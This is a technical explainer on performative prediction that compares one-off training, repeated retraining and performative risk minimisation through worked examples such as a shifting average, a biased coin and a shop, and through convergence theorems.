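# When retraining beats one-off training as a model's influence on its own data grows

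## Three ways to train a model that changes its own data

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose use changes the data they predict. In the standard example, a bank's credit model rates a loan applicant as a high default risk, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) used this example to introduce the framework that later work in the area builds on.

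A model's performative effect, or feedback, is the change that deploying it causes in the data. The bank's effect is self-fulfilling, because the prediction makes itself more likely to come true. Traffic forecasts can be self-negating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe drivers who switch to a route because a service has predicted light traffic there, and so fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one forecast will still come true after publication, provided the outcome responds continuously to forecasts.

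A developer who overlooks a model's effect on its own data notices only that the data have drifted since training, and the usual remedy for drift is to retrain. A developer could also keep the first model, or account for the effect when choosing a model. The best choice depends on how strong the effect is, what form it takes and what counts as success.

### Loss, risk and the distribution map

A model's parameters, written θ, are its adjustable numbers. In a simple credit model, they are the weights on features such as income and the number of open credit lines. Each record, Z, holds an applicant's features and whether the applicant defaulted or repaid. The loss, written loss(Z; θ), measures how badly model θ predicts that outcome, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Risk is the expected loss over a distribution of records.

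Textbook machine learning assumes a single distribution that no model can disturb. In performative prediction that is only the starting point, the base distribution, which describes the data before any model is deployed. A rule called the distribution map then gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment causes:

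PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [loss(Z; θ)]

Here E is the average over records Z drawn from D(θ). The parameters θ appear twice because they both determine the predictions and influence the data, and this causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

The map is a simplification because it always gives the same distribution for the same model, whatever came before, and describes the data only after people have finished reacting. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that traffic may settle within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a credit model works.

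### What each method does

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or one-off training, is ordinary supervised learning. The developer takes a sample from the base distribution, finds the θ with the lowest average loss on it, and deploys that model unchanged.

Repeated risk minimisation (RRM), or retraining, refits the model in each round to the distribution that the previous model caused. If θ_t is the model deployed in round t, the next model is

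θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} [loss(Z; θ)]

RRM is an idealisation because it assumes the developer can observe all of D(θ_t). Repeated empirical risk minimisation (RERM) uses finite samples instead. Perdomo and colleagues plotted the path of retraining in a credit simulation, starting from the model that best fits the base data. With this starting point, one-off training is the same as zero rounds of retraining.

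Retraining requires no theory of how people react to the model, because the new data already reflect their reactions. But every round requires new data and a new deployment, and deployments can be scarcer than data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A developer can use fewer deployments by gathering more data between them, but this requires more data in total. Data can also be slow to arrive, as when a bank waits years to learn who defaulted.

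Performative risk minimisation (PRM) covers any method that tries to minimise PR(θ) directly. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* and contrast PRM with methods that do not model the shift. PRM is difficult because a developer observes D(θ) only for models already deployed and must infer it for the others.

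One way round this is to know the effect in advance. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study performative empirical risk minimisation (PERM), which combines a single sample from the base distribution with a known formula for the effect. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, estimate the formula instead. The developer deploys several exploratory models, often chosen at random, and records the data that follow each one. The developer then fits a formula for the effect to those records and computes the best model under it. Other methods use no formula and search by deploying trial models, which is usually much slower.

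| Method | Data | Deployments | Knowledge of the effect | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | One base-distribution sample | One | None | Best fit to the base distribution |
| RRM | All of D(θ_t) in each round | One per round | None | Stable point |
| RERM | A finite sample from D(θ_t) in each round | One per round | None | Stable point, up to sampling error |
| PRM with a known formula (PERM) | One base-distribution sample | One | The formula, at least approximately | Performative optimum |
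| PRM with a fitted formula | Samples from the exploratory models | Many exploratory, one final | The general form of the formula | Performative optimum, if the form is right |
| PRM by search | Samples from every model tried | Usually many | General limits, such as how fast the data can shift | Performative optimum |

The deployment counts for retraining assume that the data come from the real world. A developer with a good simulator of the effect can run every round in the simulator and deploy only the final model. Kirev and colleagues tested retraining in roughly this way: they kept the features of one base sample fixed and redrew the labels each round from the known formula. This gives retraining the same information as PERM, so the comparison is very different from one in which the retrainer knows nothing about the effect and has to deploy a model in every round.

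### Stable points and performative optima

If retraining converges, it must converge to a stable point, which is a model that fits the data it causes best, so refitting returns it unchanged. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Testing whether a model is stable means comparing it with other models on the data it causes, while testing whether it is optimal means evaluating each model on the data that model would cause.

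The answers can differ because a small change in θ affects performative risk in two ways. It changes the model's predictions on the existing data, and it shifts the data themselves. At a stable point (away from the edge of the permitted parameters), no small change lowers the risk through the first effect. The second effect may still offer an improvement, but retraining will not find it because every refit holds the current data fixed. At the optimum, the two effects cancel.

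Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these channels learning and steering. A stable credit model may accurately predict the defaults that its own high interest rates produce. A different model might lead to lower rates and more predictable repayment, but the bank's current records would not show this. A developer can check stability by collecting data under the deployed model, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does any better. Optimality is harder to certify because it depends on how every other model would perform after deployment. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) takes its title from this contrast, since people in an echo chamber hear nothing that counts against their views.

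If deploying the model doesn't change the data, D(θ) equals the base distribution for every θ, so the best fit to the base data, the stable point and the optimum coincide. Any gap between these three targets therefore comes from the performative effect.

### Measuring the strength of an effect

The usual measure of strength is sensitivity, ε. It relies on the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, between two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work, counted as earth moved times distance, that turns one pile into the other. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

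W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. In the credit simulator that Perdomo and colleagues built, applicants can adjust three features, among them the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Each applicant shifts those features from x to x − εθ. Two models one unit apart therefore leave the same applicant at most ε apart. The cheaper it is for applicants to change a feature, the larger ε becomes.

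How far the refitted model moves when the data shift also depends on two properties of the loss. The first is strong convexity with constant γ, which means that the loss, as a function of the parameters, has upward curvature of at least γ everywhere. The best fit is then unique, and a larger γ limits how far it can move for a given shift in the data. The second is smoothness with constant β, which means that moving a record by one unit changes the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters by at most β. A smaller β therefore limits how much each record can affect the fit. Retraining provably converges when ε is below γ/β.

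Values of ε from different studies usually cannot be compared directly, because ε depends on the units of the features. If a one-feature version of the credit simulator recorded income in cents instead of euros, every income figure would be 100 times larger, and the parameter would have to be 100 times smaller to give the same predictions. The data would then move 100 times as far for a parameter change one hundredth the size, so ε would be 10,000 times larger even though applicants behaved the same way. Perdomo and colleagues rescaled their features to zero mean and unit variance, and their values of ε are meaningful only on that scale. Farina and Perdomo use the ratio ρ = εβ/γ (they write L for the sensitivity), which stays the same when euros become cents. This makes ρ safer for comparing studies when β and γ are available.

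Many experiments do not report ε at all. They turn a dial of their own, and the dials do not all run the same way:

- Kirev and colleagues use a dial a between 0 and 1. On their synthetic data the effect is weak near 0 and strong near 1. On their credit and income data it is strong near 0 and weak near 1.
- Lin and Zrnic model a self-fulfilling effect with a weight that runs from 0, no effect, to 1, where every outcome matches its prediction.
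- *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) has a dial α for which 0 is the full effect and larger values weaken it.
- Kehrenberg and colleagues, in a summary of the credit-style response, write the shift as θ divided by ε. A large ε there means a weak effect, the reverse of the convention in Perdomo and colleagues.

ε also doesn't measure an effect's direction, so a self-fulfilling effect and a self-negating one can have the same ε but pull the model in opposite directions. Some effects have no finite ε. For example, when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, a tiny change in the model can move a patient across the cut-off and abruptly change their likely outcome. For this reason, Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak, smoothly varying effects "patently false in practice", and they cite evidence from medicine, education and online search.

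### Three separate comparisons

"Does it pay to account for feedback?" bundles together three questions, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

The definitions alone don't determine whether retraining beats one-off training. Each refit corrects the mismatch between the model and its current data, but deploying the refitted model changes the data again. Miller and colleagues constructed a problem in which, over a range of effect strengths, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, so keeping any other starting model would give lower risk than retraining it to convergence.

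The exact performative optimum does at least as well as one-off training, since by definition no model has lower performative risk. In practice, a PRM method can miss that optimum. Lin and Zrnic split its error into a part that shrinks with more data and a part that remains however large the sample, because the method uses a wrong formula for the model's effect on its data.

*Does PRM beat retraining?* The optimum cannot do worse than retraining here either, but its advantage may be negligible. On credit data, Kirev and colleagues found that retraining reached the same classifier as PERM under one version of the model's effect on its data and oscillated between two classifiers under another. PRM could therefore greatly outperform one-off training without outperforming retraining.

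The best method can also depend on how success is measured. Convergence means only that successive models have stopped changing, and they can settle on one with high performative risk. Even a good final model may not be worth it if the developer had to deploy many bad ones to reach it. A bank that counts its losses over every round of lending could rank the methods differently from one that looks only at the last model.

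## Examples that can be solved exactly

When a formula gives the whole distribution map and the model has one parameter, a few lines of algebra are enough to find which method has the lowest performative risk. The four examples below assume unlimited data in every round, so there is no sampling noise. They do not show how common each kind of effect is.

### A model that shifts the average

Suppose the model is a single number θ that forecasts an outcome z. The outcome is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean b + εθ, where b is the mean before any forecast and ε is the amount each unit of forecast moves the mean. The loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)².

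Miller and colleagues use this example without a baseline. One-off training then picks θ = 0, which is already stable and optimal, so there is nothing to compare. This report adds the baseline and the comparison of methods below. Perdomo and colleagues use a noiseless version with b = 1 to show that retraining can diverge.

Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between its mean and the forecast, so

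PR(θ) = ½ + ½(b + εθ − θ)²

The first term, ½, comes from the variance, and no forecast can remove it. The second term is the excess risk, which is zero when the forecast equals the mean it causes, at θ = b/(1 − ε). This is the stable point, and it is also the performative optimum because the excess risk cannot be negative.

One-off training fits the base mean and deploys θ = b. The mean then moves to b + εb, so the forecast is off by εb and the excess is ½b²ε².

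Retraining sets each new forecast to the mean that the last one caused, θ_{t+1} = b + εθ_t. The new forecast would be exactly right if the mean stayed still. But the forecast has just changed by the size of the old error, and this moves the mean by ε times that amount. Each refit therefore multiplies the error by ε and the excess by ε². Retraining beats one-off training from the first refit if |ε| is below 1, and loses to it from the first refit if |ε| is above 1. (The general convergence threshold γ/β is also 1 here.)

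With b = 1, the excess risk develops as follows:

| ε | Stable point and optimum | One-off training | After 1 refit | After 5 refits | After 10 refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | −5 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 4.46 | 27.6 |

At ε = 0.2, one-off training, which ignores the feedback, has little excess loss, and one refit removes 96% of it. At ε = 0.9, the excess loss is twenty times larger, and each refit removes only 19% of what remains. Reducing the excess loss to 1% of its one-off value takes 2 refits at ε = 0.2, 4 at 0.5, 22 at 0.9 and 230 at 0.99.

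For any fixed number of refits, the benefit of retraining first grows with the strength of the feedback, ε, and then shrinks. This matters when deployments are scarce. A single refit lowers the risk by ½b²ε²(1 − ε²), which rises until ε is about 0.71 and then falls to zero at ε = 1. With ten refits, the benefit peaks when ε is about 0.89.

At ε = 1, the outcome averages b more than the forecast, whatever the forecast is. Each refit adds b to the forecast but leaves the gap unchanged, so there is no stable point. Every model has the same risk.

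The sign of ε changes the path of the forecasts but not the excess risk. At ε = −0.5, the forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, alternating around the stable point of 0.67. With a positive ε below 1, they approach their stable point from one side.

### Using retraining data when retraining diverges

At ε = 1.2 there is still an optimal forecast, −5. It causes a mean of 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5, so it is correct on average. Retraining moves away from it, giving successive forecasts of 1, 2.2 and 3.64.

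*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the stable point can still be calculated from these diverging models. The changes between them are 1.2 and 1.44, and the ratio of the second to the first gives ε = 1.44/1.2 = 1.2. The baseline is then 2.2 − 1.2 × 1 = 1, and the stable point is 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5. The developer can stop retraining after two refits and deploy −5 directly. This is PRM with a fitted formula, and it works only if the effect is linear and keeps the same strength from round to round.

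Hardt's setting is more general. The model makes a separate prediction for each item, such as the time a visitor will spend watching a video. The average outcome equals a stable signal, such as the video's quality, plus a multiple of the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Deployment may also change how often each kind of video appears, as long as none disappears. For each kind of video, refitting still follows the recursion above, with the stable signal in place of b.

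Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge under any positive feedback. Adding ½λθ² to the loss in each refit divides the next forecast by 1 + λ, so retraining converges whenever |ε| is below 1 + λ. The forecast can still be inaccurate. At ε = 1.2 and b = 1, Hardt's suggested penalty of λ = 2ε makes the forecast settle at 0.45. By the risk formula above, its excess risk is 0.60, better than the 0.72 of one-off training but worse than the 0.50 of always forecasting zero.

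Hardt's result is more useful for ranking, because the penalised predictions still order the videos by quality. When ε exceeds 1, the formula for the stable point of the unpenalised loss has a negative sign, so the best videos get the lowest predictions, and the platform's display choices then make those predictions come true. The stable point therefore suits a platform that wants accurate predictions, but not one that wants the best videos on top.

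### Judging the model on the original data

Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, study a version of the shifting average with many features. They judge the final model by its risk on the base distribution rather than its performative risk, partly because a model can achieve a low loss on its own data by pushing people towards outcomes that are easy to predict. With unlimited data and no penalty, their stable point has zero excess risk on the data it causes but generally positive excess risk on the base data.

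The same reversal occurs in the one-number example. On the base data, one-off training has no excess, while the stable point has an excess of ½b²ε²/(1 − ε)². With b = 1, this excess is 0.03 at ε = 0.2 and 40.5 at ε = 0.9. A developer who wants the model to describe the world as it was before deployment should not retrain without a correction.

Cyffers and colleagues find that the best penalty by this measure is, to a first approximation, proportional to the average strength of the feedback. In the one-number example, setting λ = ε cancels the feedback exactly, and retraining converges to b. If the effect is self-negating, the required penalty is negative, so it rewards large forecasts.

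### The biased coin

In the shifting average example, the best a model can do is correctly predict the mean it causes. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how this changes when the model also affects how random the outcomes are.

Each record has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and a yes-or-no outcome Y. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The number μ, between 0 and ½, is the feature's real effect before any model is deployed. The loss is squared error. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) retells the example as loan repayment. With μ = 0.1 and no model, 60% of applicants with X = +1 repay, and 40% of those with X = −1 do. A positive ε makes the predictions self-fulfilling for both groups.

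Retraining follows the same recursion as before, θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t. One-off training gives θ = μ, and retraining converges to μ/(1 − ε). The optimum is different this time, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is largest when its probability is ½. If m = μ + εθ is the distance of the true probability from ½, then

PR(θ) = (¼ − m²) + (m − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The first bracket is the randomness of the outcome, and the second is the squared gap between the true and the predicted probability. Retraining closes the gap. A model can also lower its risk by pushing the true probability away from ½, and the minimum of the whole expression is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Substituting the three values of θ gives these performative risks:

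- one-off training: ¼ − μ²(1 + 2ε)
- stable point: ¼ − μ²/(1 − ε)²
- optimum: ¼ − μ²/(1 − 2ε)

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues print the risks of the stable point and the optimum. The risk of one-off training and the comparisons that follow are further calculations from the formula. The gap between one-off training and the optimum is 4ε²μ²/(1 − 2ε), and retraining to convergence closes this fraction of it:

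(3 − 2ε)(1 − 2ε) / (4(1 − ε)²)

The fraction does not depend on μ. It is close to three quarters when feedback is weak and falls as self-fulfilling feedback grows. For μ = 0.1, where one-off training always gives θ = 0.1, the numbers are:

| ε | Stable θ | Optimal θ | Risk, one-off | Risk, stable point | Risk, optimum | Share of gap closed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.2460 | 0.2441 | 0.2438 | 85% |
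| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.2380 | 0.2377 | 0.2375 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.2360 | 0.2344 | 0.2333 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.2340 | 0.2296 | 0.2250 | 49% |

The share alone can mislead. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining's improvement over one-off training grows from 0.0003 to 0.0044, while its shortfall from the optimum grows faster, from 0.0002 to 0.0046. Stronger feedback therefore makes retraining more worthwhile but also gives a developer more reason to go beyond it.

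At ε = 0.3, the optimal model has a lower loss than the one-off and stable models, although its probabilities are the least accurate, because it makes both groups' behaviour more predictable. For the X = +1 applicants, one-off training predicts that 60% will repay, and 63% do. The stable model correctly predicts 64.3%. The optimal model predicts 75%, but only 67.5% repay. For the X = −1 applicants, the optimal model predicts 25%, and 32.5% repay, compared with 35.7% under the stable model.

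Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss would be 0.0115 higher than the stable model's. But deploying the optimal model changes the data, which lowers its loss by 0.0161, so its final loss is 0.0046 lower than the stable model's.

With a negative ε, a prediction of high repayment makes repayment less likely, and the optimal model makes milder predictions than the stable one. At ε = −0.3, stopping after one refit works better than retraining to convergence. The first refit moves θ from 0.1 to 0.07, past the stable point of 0.077 and towards the optimum of 0.063, which closes 96% of the gap in loss between the original model and the optimum. The second moves θ back to 0.079, so only 81% of the gap is closed, and further refits settle at 85%.

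### A model that changes only the spread

Retraining can also have no effect. In another example from Miller and colleagues, outcomes follow a normal distribution whose mean is always μ and whose standard deviation is ε times the size of the forecast θ. For instance, a published price target might attract speculators on both sides, so that a higher target makes the price swing more widely around the same average.

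The loss is again half the squared error. The mean minimises it on any fixed set of data, so one-off training gives θ = μ. Every refit also gives μ, because the wider spread does not move the mean. Retraining therefore never improves on one-off training, and it converges at once at any strength, including strengths at which it diverges in the shifting-average example.

The performative risk does depend on the spread:

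PR(θ) = ½ε²θ² + ½(μ − θ)²

The risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 + ε²). This optimal forecast is too low, because a lower forecast reduces the swings. The risk is ½μ²ε² for both one-off training and retraining, and ½μ²ε²/(1 + ε²) at the optimum. PRM therefore removes a share ε²/(1 + ε²) of the risk, which is 4% at ε = 0.2, 50% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 2. Estimating this kind of feedback may not be worth the trouble when it is weak, but only PRM helps when it is strong.

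Miller and colleagues give a more extreme case in which every model is stable. An outcome has an exponential distribution with mean θx, where x is a positive feature, and the model predicts θx. Whatever θ the developer deploys, the predictions are right on average, so a refit returns the same θ. But an exponential outcome varies more as its mean grows, so the risk rises with θ² and the optimum is θ = 0. Testing for stability therefore can't distinguish good models from bad ones in this example.

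### Retraining that finds the worst model

The earlier problem in which retraining converges to the highest performative risk also comes from Miller and colleagues. When the loss constants β and γ both equal 1, the loss is −θz + ½θ², and deploying θ makes every outcome εθ.

A shop gives the formula a concrete meaning, though this illustration is not theirs. Let θ be the amount of a product that the shop stocks and z the demand for it. The shop earns θz and pays a cost of ½θ², so the loss is cost minus revenue, and a negative loss is a profit. A fuller display attracts more buyers, which is why demand depends on θ. Substituting z = εθ gives

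PR(θ) = (½ − ε)θ²

When ε is above ½, this curve opens downward and peaks at θ = 0, so the lowest risk is at an edge of the permitted range. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, the optima are θ = −1 and θ = 1.

Suppose that ε = 0.75 and that demand in the base data is 1, so one-off training stocks θ = 1. That is already an optimum. Retraining sets the next stock equal to the demand just observed, which is 0.75 times the last stock:

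| Refits | Stock θ | Demand caused | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-off training) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each refit is the right response to current demand but reduces the demand that follows. Retraining converges smoothly while the profit disappears. The loss grows with the range of stock levels the shop can choose from. If the shop could stock up to 10 units, the gap between the stable point and the optimum would be 25 instead of 0.25.

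The starting point matters too. If base demand were 0, the two methods would tie, because one-off training would stock nothing and retraining would stay at the worst model.

This example is close to the shifting average, because its loss, −θz + ½θ², equals ½(z − θ)² − ½z². The extra term, −½z², does not contain θ, so retraining produces exactly the same models under the shop's loss as under the squared error. Under the squared error alone, the models' risks would fall from 0.031 to 0.018 to 0.010. Under the shop's loss they rise, because the shop also gains from high demand, and retraining lets demand shrink. Retraining can therefore count as an improvement or a failure, depending on whether the developer cares only about accuracy or also about the outcomes.

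The ranking of the methods also changes more than once as ε grows. Suppose the shop starts at θ = 0.5 and θ must still lie between −1 and 1.

- At ε = 0.25, retraining lowers the risk from 0.06 to 0, the optimum.
- At ε = 0.75, it raises the risk from −0.06 to 0, the maximum.
- At ε = 1.2, demand exceeds the stock each time, and the shop restocks upwards until it reaches θ = 1. The risk falls from −0.18 to −0.70, which is again the optimum.

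The changes come at ½, which is the general threshold γ/(2β), and at 1, which is γ/β. In this example, retraining works well at the strength where theory does not guarantee convergence, but it also fails at a strength where convergence is certain.

Retraining can do harm even when feedback is very weak, if the loss has no curvature. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives an example in which the loss is zθ, the outcome z has mean a₁θ + a₀, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. The stable point is −a₀/a₁, twice the optimum of −a₀/(2a₁). When a₁ is larger than a₀, retraining reaches neither point, because the loss is linear in θ and each refit sets θ to −1 or 1.

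When a₁ = 1 and a₀ = ½, one-off training gives θ = −1, with a risk of 0.5. The first refit moves θ to 1, with a risk of 1.5, the next moves it back to −1, and the cycle repeats. Retraining is therefore worse than one-off training half the time and never better. Dividing a₁ and a₀ by 100 makes the feedback a hundred times weaker, but θ still alternates between −1 and 1.

### Different results at the same strength

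At ε = 0.75, retraining helps in one of these examples, makes no difference in another and does harm in a third. In the shifting average with b = 1, feedback adds 0.28 to the loss of one-off training, and retraining eventually removes all of it. When only the spread changes and μ = 1, feedback also adds 0.28, but retraining removes none of it. In the shop, retraining reduces a profit of 0.25 to zero. The ratio β/γ is 1 in all three examples, so the unit-free measure ρ = εβ/γ is also 0.75 in each and can't be used to predict whether retraining will help.

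The table ranks the methods by performative risk, taking retraining to convergence where it converges.

| Example | Strength | Ranking | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting average | \|ε\| below 1, not 0 | Retraining and PRM tie, ahead of one-off training | The model moves only the mean, so correcting the forecast is all there is to gain |
| Shifting average | \|ε\| above 1 | PRM, then one-off training, then retraining | Each refit causes a larger error than the one it corrects |
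| Biased coin, μ = 0.1 | ε from −0.3 to 0.3, not 0 | PRM, then retraining, then one-off training | The model also changes how random the outcomes are |
| Spread only | Any ε above 0 | PRM, then retraining and one-off training tie | The best fit depends on the mean, which never moves |
| Shop, starting at θ = 1 | ε below ½ | Retraining and PRM tie, ahead of one-off training | The cost of stock outweighs the demand it creates |
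| Shop, starting at θ = 1 | ε between ½ and 1 | One-off training and PRM tie, ahead of retraining | Stock creates enough demand to pay for itself, but each refit cuts it |

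## Theorems on whether retraining converges

In each of the solved examples, a formula showed whether retraining would converge, but developers rarely have such a formula. The theorems in this section instead assume general limits on how far a new model can move the data and on how sharply the loss curves. Almost all of them concern stability, so retraining can meet their conditions and still end with a higher performative risk than one-off training.

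### The convergence threshold

Let G(θ) be the model that a developer gets by refitting to D(θ), the data that model θ causes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss is strongly convex with constant γ and smooth with constant β, and the distribution map has sensitivity ε, then any two models θ and θ′ satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

The factor εβ/γ is the ratio ρ from the first section. When ε is below γ/β, ρ is below 1, so a refit brings any two models closer together.

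The proof tracks the average slope of the loss with respect to the parameters:

1. G(θ) is the best fit to D(θ), so the slope there is zero on that data.
2. Now replace D(θ) with D(θ′). The records move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The slope at G(θ) on the new data is therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
3. The best fit to the new data is G(θ′). Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from it, so the slope at G(θ) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
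4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives the theorem.

(At the edge of the permitted parameters the slope need not be zero, but a similar argument gives the same result.)

A map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, by a standard result known as Banach's fixed-point theorem. Here the fixed point is the stable model. Each refit multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ, so after t refits the distance is at most ρᵗ times its starting value. Perdomo and colleagues express this as a number of rounds: retraining comes within a distance δ of the stable point after at most

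(1/(1 − ρ)) × ln(starting distance/δ)

refits, rounded up. To cut the distance to 1% of its starting value, this formula gives 6 refits at ρ = 0.2, 47 at 0.9 and 461 at 0.99. The shifting average actually needs 3, 44 and 459, so the formula is nearly exact close to the threshold.

The threshold γ/β describes the worst case, so retraining may still converge above it, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. When the model changes only the spread of the data, retraining converges however strong the model's influence is. In the credit simulation, it converged at some strengths above γ/β.

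Retraining can also converge to the stable point by taking one gradient step on each round's data instead of refitting fully. Perdomo and colleagues proved this only for a smaller range, ε at most γ/(β + γ), and asked whether this tighter limit was necessary or a weakness of their proof. *Partially Performative Prediction* proves convergence over the whole range up to γ/β with a suitable step size.

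### Why the assumptions matter

No proof can raise the threshold without further assumptions, because the shifting average stops converging exactly there, at ε = 1.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge however weak the model's influence on its data is, as the earlier example from Izzo and colleagues showed. In a simpler counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes every outcome y equal to εθ. The outcomes have the same sign as θ, so the loss on them is lowest at the opposite end of the range. From any start except 0, the models alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. The performative risk is εβθ², so the best model is θ = 0, which is also the stable point. Retraining never reaches it and instead alternates between the two worst models.

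Retraining may have no stable point to find if a small change in the model can make the data jump. In another of their examples, θ is a forecast between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and every outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. For illustration, suppose a school forecasts the share of a class that will drop out and gives the class extra help if the forecast is at least half, and the help always works. After a forecast of 1, the class gets help and nobody drops out, so the next forecast is 0. The class then gets no help and everyone drops out, so the forecast returns to 1.

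The forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 have the highest possible loss, 1, in every round, while a constant forecast of ½ has the lowest, ¼. If half the students dropped out before the school made any forecasts, one-off training would find ½ immediately.

Feedback above the threshold can also create several stable points. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one exists whenever ε is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the permitted parameters form a closed, bounded range. In the shifting average with b = 1, ε = 1.2 and forecasts limited to between −10 and 10, the forecast −5 is stable, as before. The forecast 10 is now stable too, because it causes a mean of 13 and no permitted forecast is closer to 13. For the same reason, −10 is stable. Starting from the one-off forecast of 1, retraining reaches 10 at the sixth refit and stays there. Its excess risk is then 4.5, about six times the 0.72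 for one-off training.

### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every performative optimum, where L_z is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit.

To see why, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss on that data at least ½γd² higher than the stable model's. When each model is evaluated on the data it produces, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. Switching from the stable model's data to the optimal model's data must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least ½γd². The two datasets differ by at most εd, so the switch can change the loss by at most L_zεd. Hence ½γd² ≤ L_zεd, which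 gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The stable point's performative risk exceeds the optimum's by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the parameters.

These bounds are useful only if they are small compared with the differences between the models a developer might deploy. In the shop example, suppose the stock θ must lie between −R and R. Then L_z = R and γ = 1, so the distance bound is 2Rε. At ε = ½ every stock level has the same risk, so θ = R is an optimum, and its distance from the stable point, 0, equals the bound. Above ½, the bound is larger than R, so it rules out no permitted model. At ε = 0.75 and R = 10, the risk bound is 375, while the true gap is 25.

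The bound can also be infinite when the true distance is zero. In the shifting average, the stable point is the optimum, but squared error gets steeper without limit as an outcome moves away from the forecast. If outcomes can take any value, L_z is therefore infinite, and so is the bound.

Neither the convergence theorem nor the distance bound compares retraining with one-off training. The theorem does limit how much retraining can change the model when θ = 0 leaves the data undisturbed, as in the credit simulator. One-off training then gives G(0), so its distance from the stable point is at most ρ times the stable point's distance from zero. Weaker feedback lowers ρ, which makes retraining safer but leaves it less to correct. At ρ = 0.05, retraining changes the one-off model's parameters by at most 5% of the stable model's size.

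The theorems don't show whether that correction is an improvement. In the shop at ε = 0.75, it made the model worse.

### Measuring the effect through predictions

The convergence theorem does not apply to most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Parameters are also a poor measure of what people react to, since an applicant responds to a credit score, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same scores.

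*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore measures the distance between models by the average difference in their predictions over the base distribution. Many common losses are convex in the prediction even when they are not convex in the parameters. Squared error, for instance, has γ = 1.

In exchange, they needed a stricter limit on how the data respond. They replaced the Wasserstein-1 distance with the χ² divergence, which compares how often each record occurs under two distributions. Let ε_χ be the largest χ² divergence per unit of squared distance between predictions. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and suppose no kind of record becomes more than C times rarer than in the base data. Each refit then multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

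√(C ε_χ) M/γ

and retraining converges if this factor is below 1. The result assumes that averaging the predictions of two permitted models always gives another permitted model. A neural network of fixed size generally fails this test. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues proved a weaker result for squared error: the factor doubles, and retraining converges only to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network becomes better at approximating the best fit.

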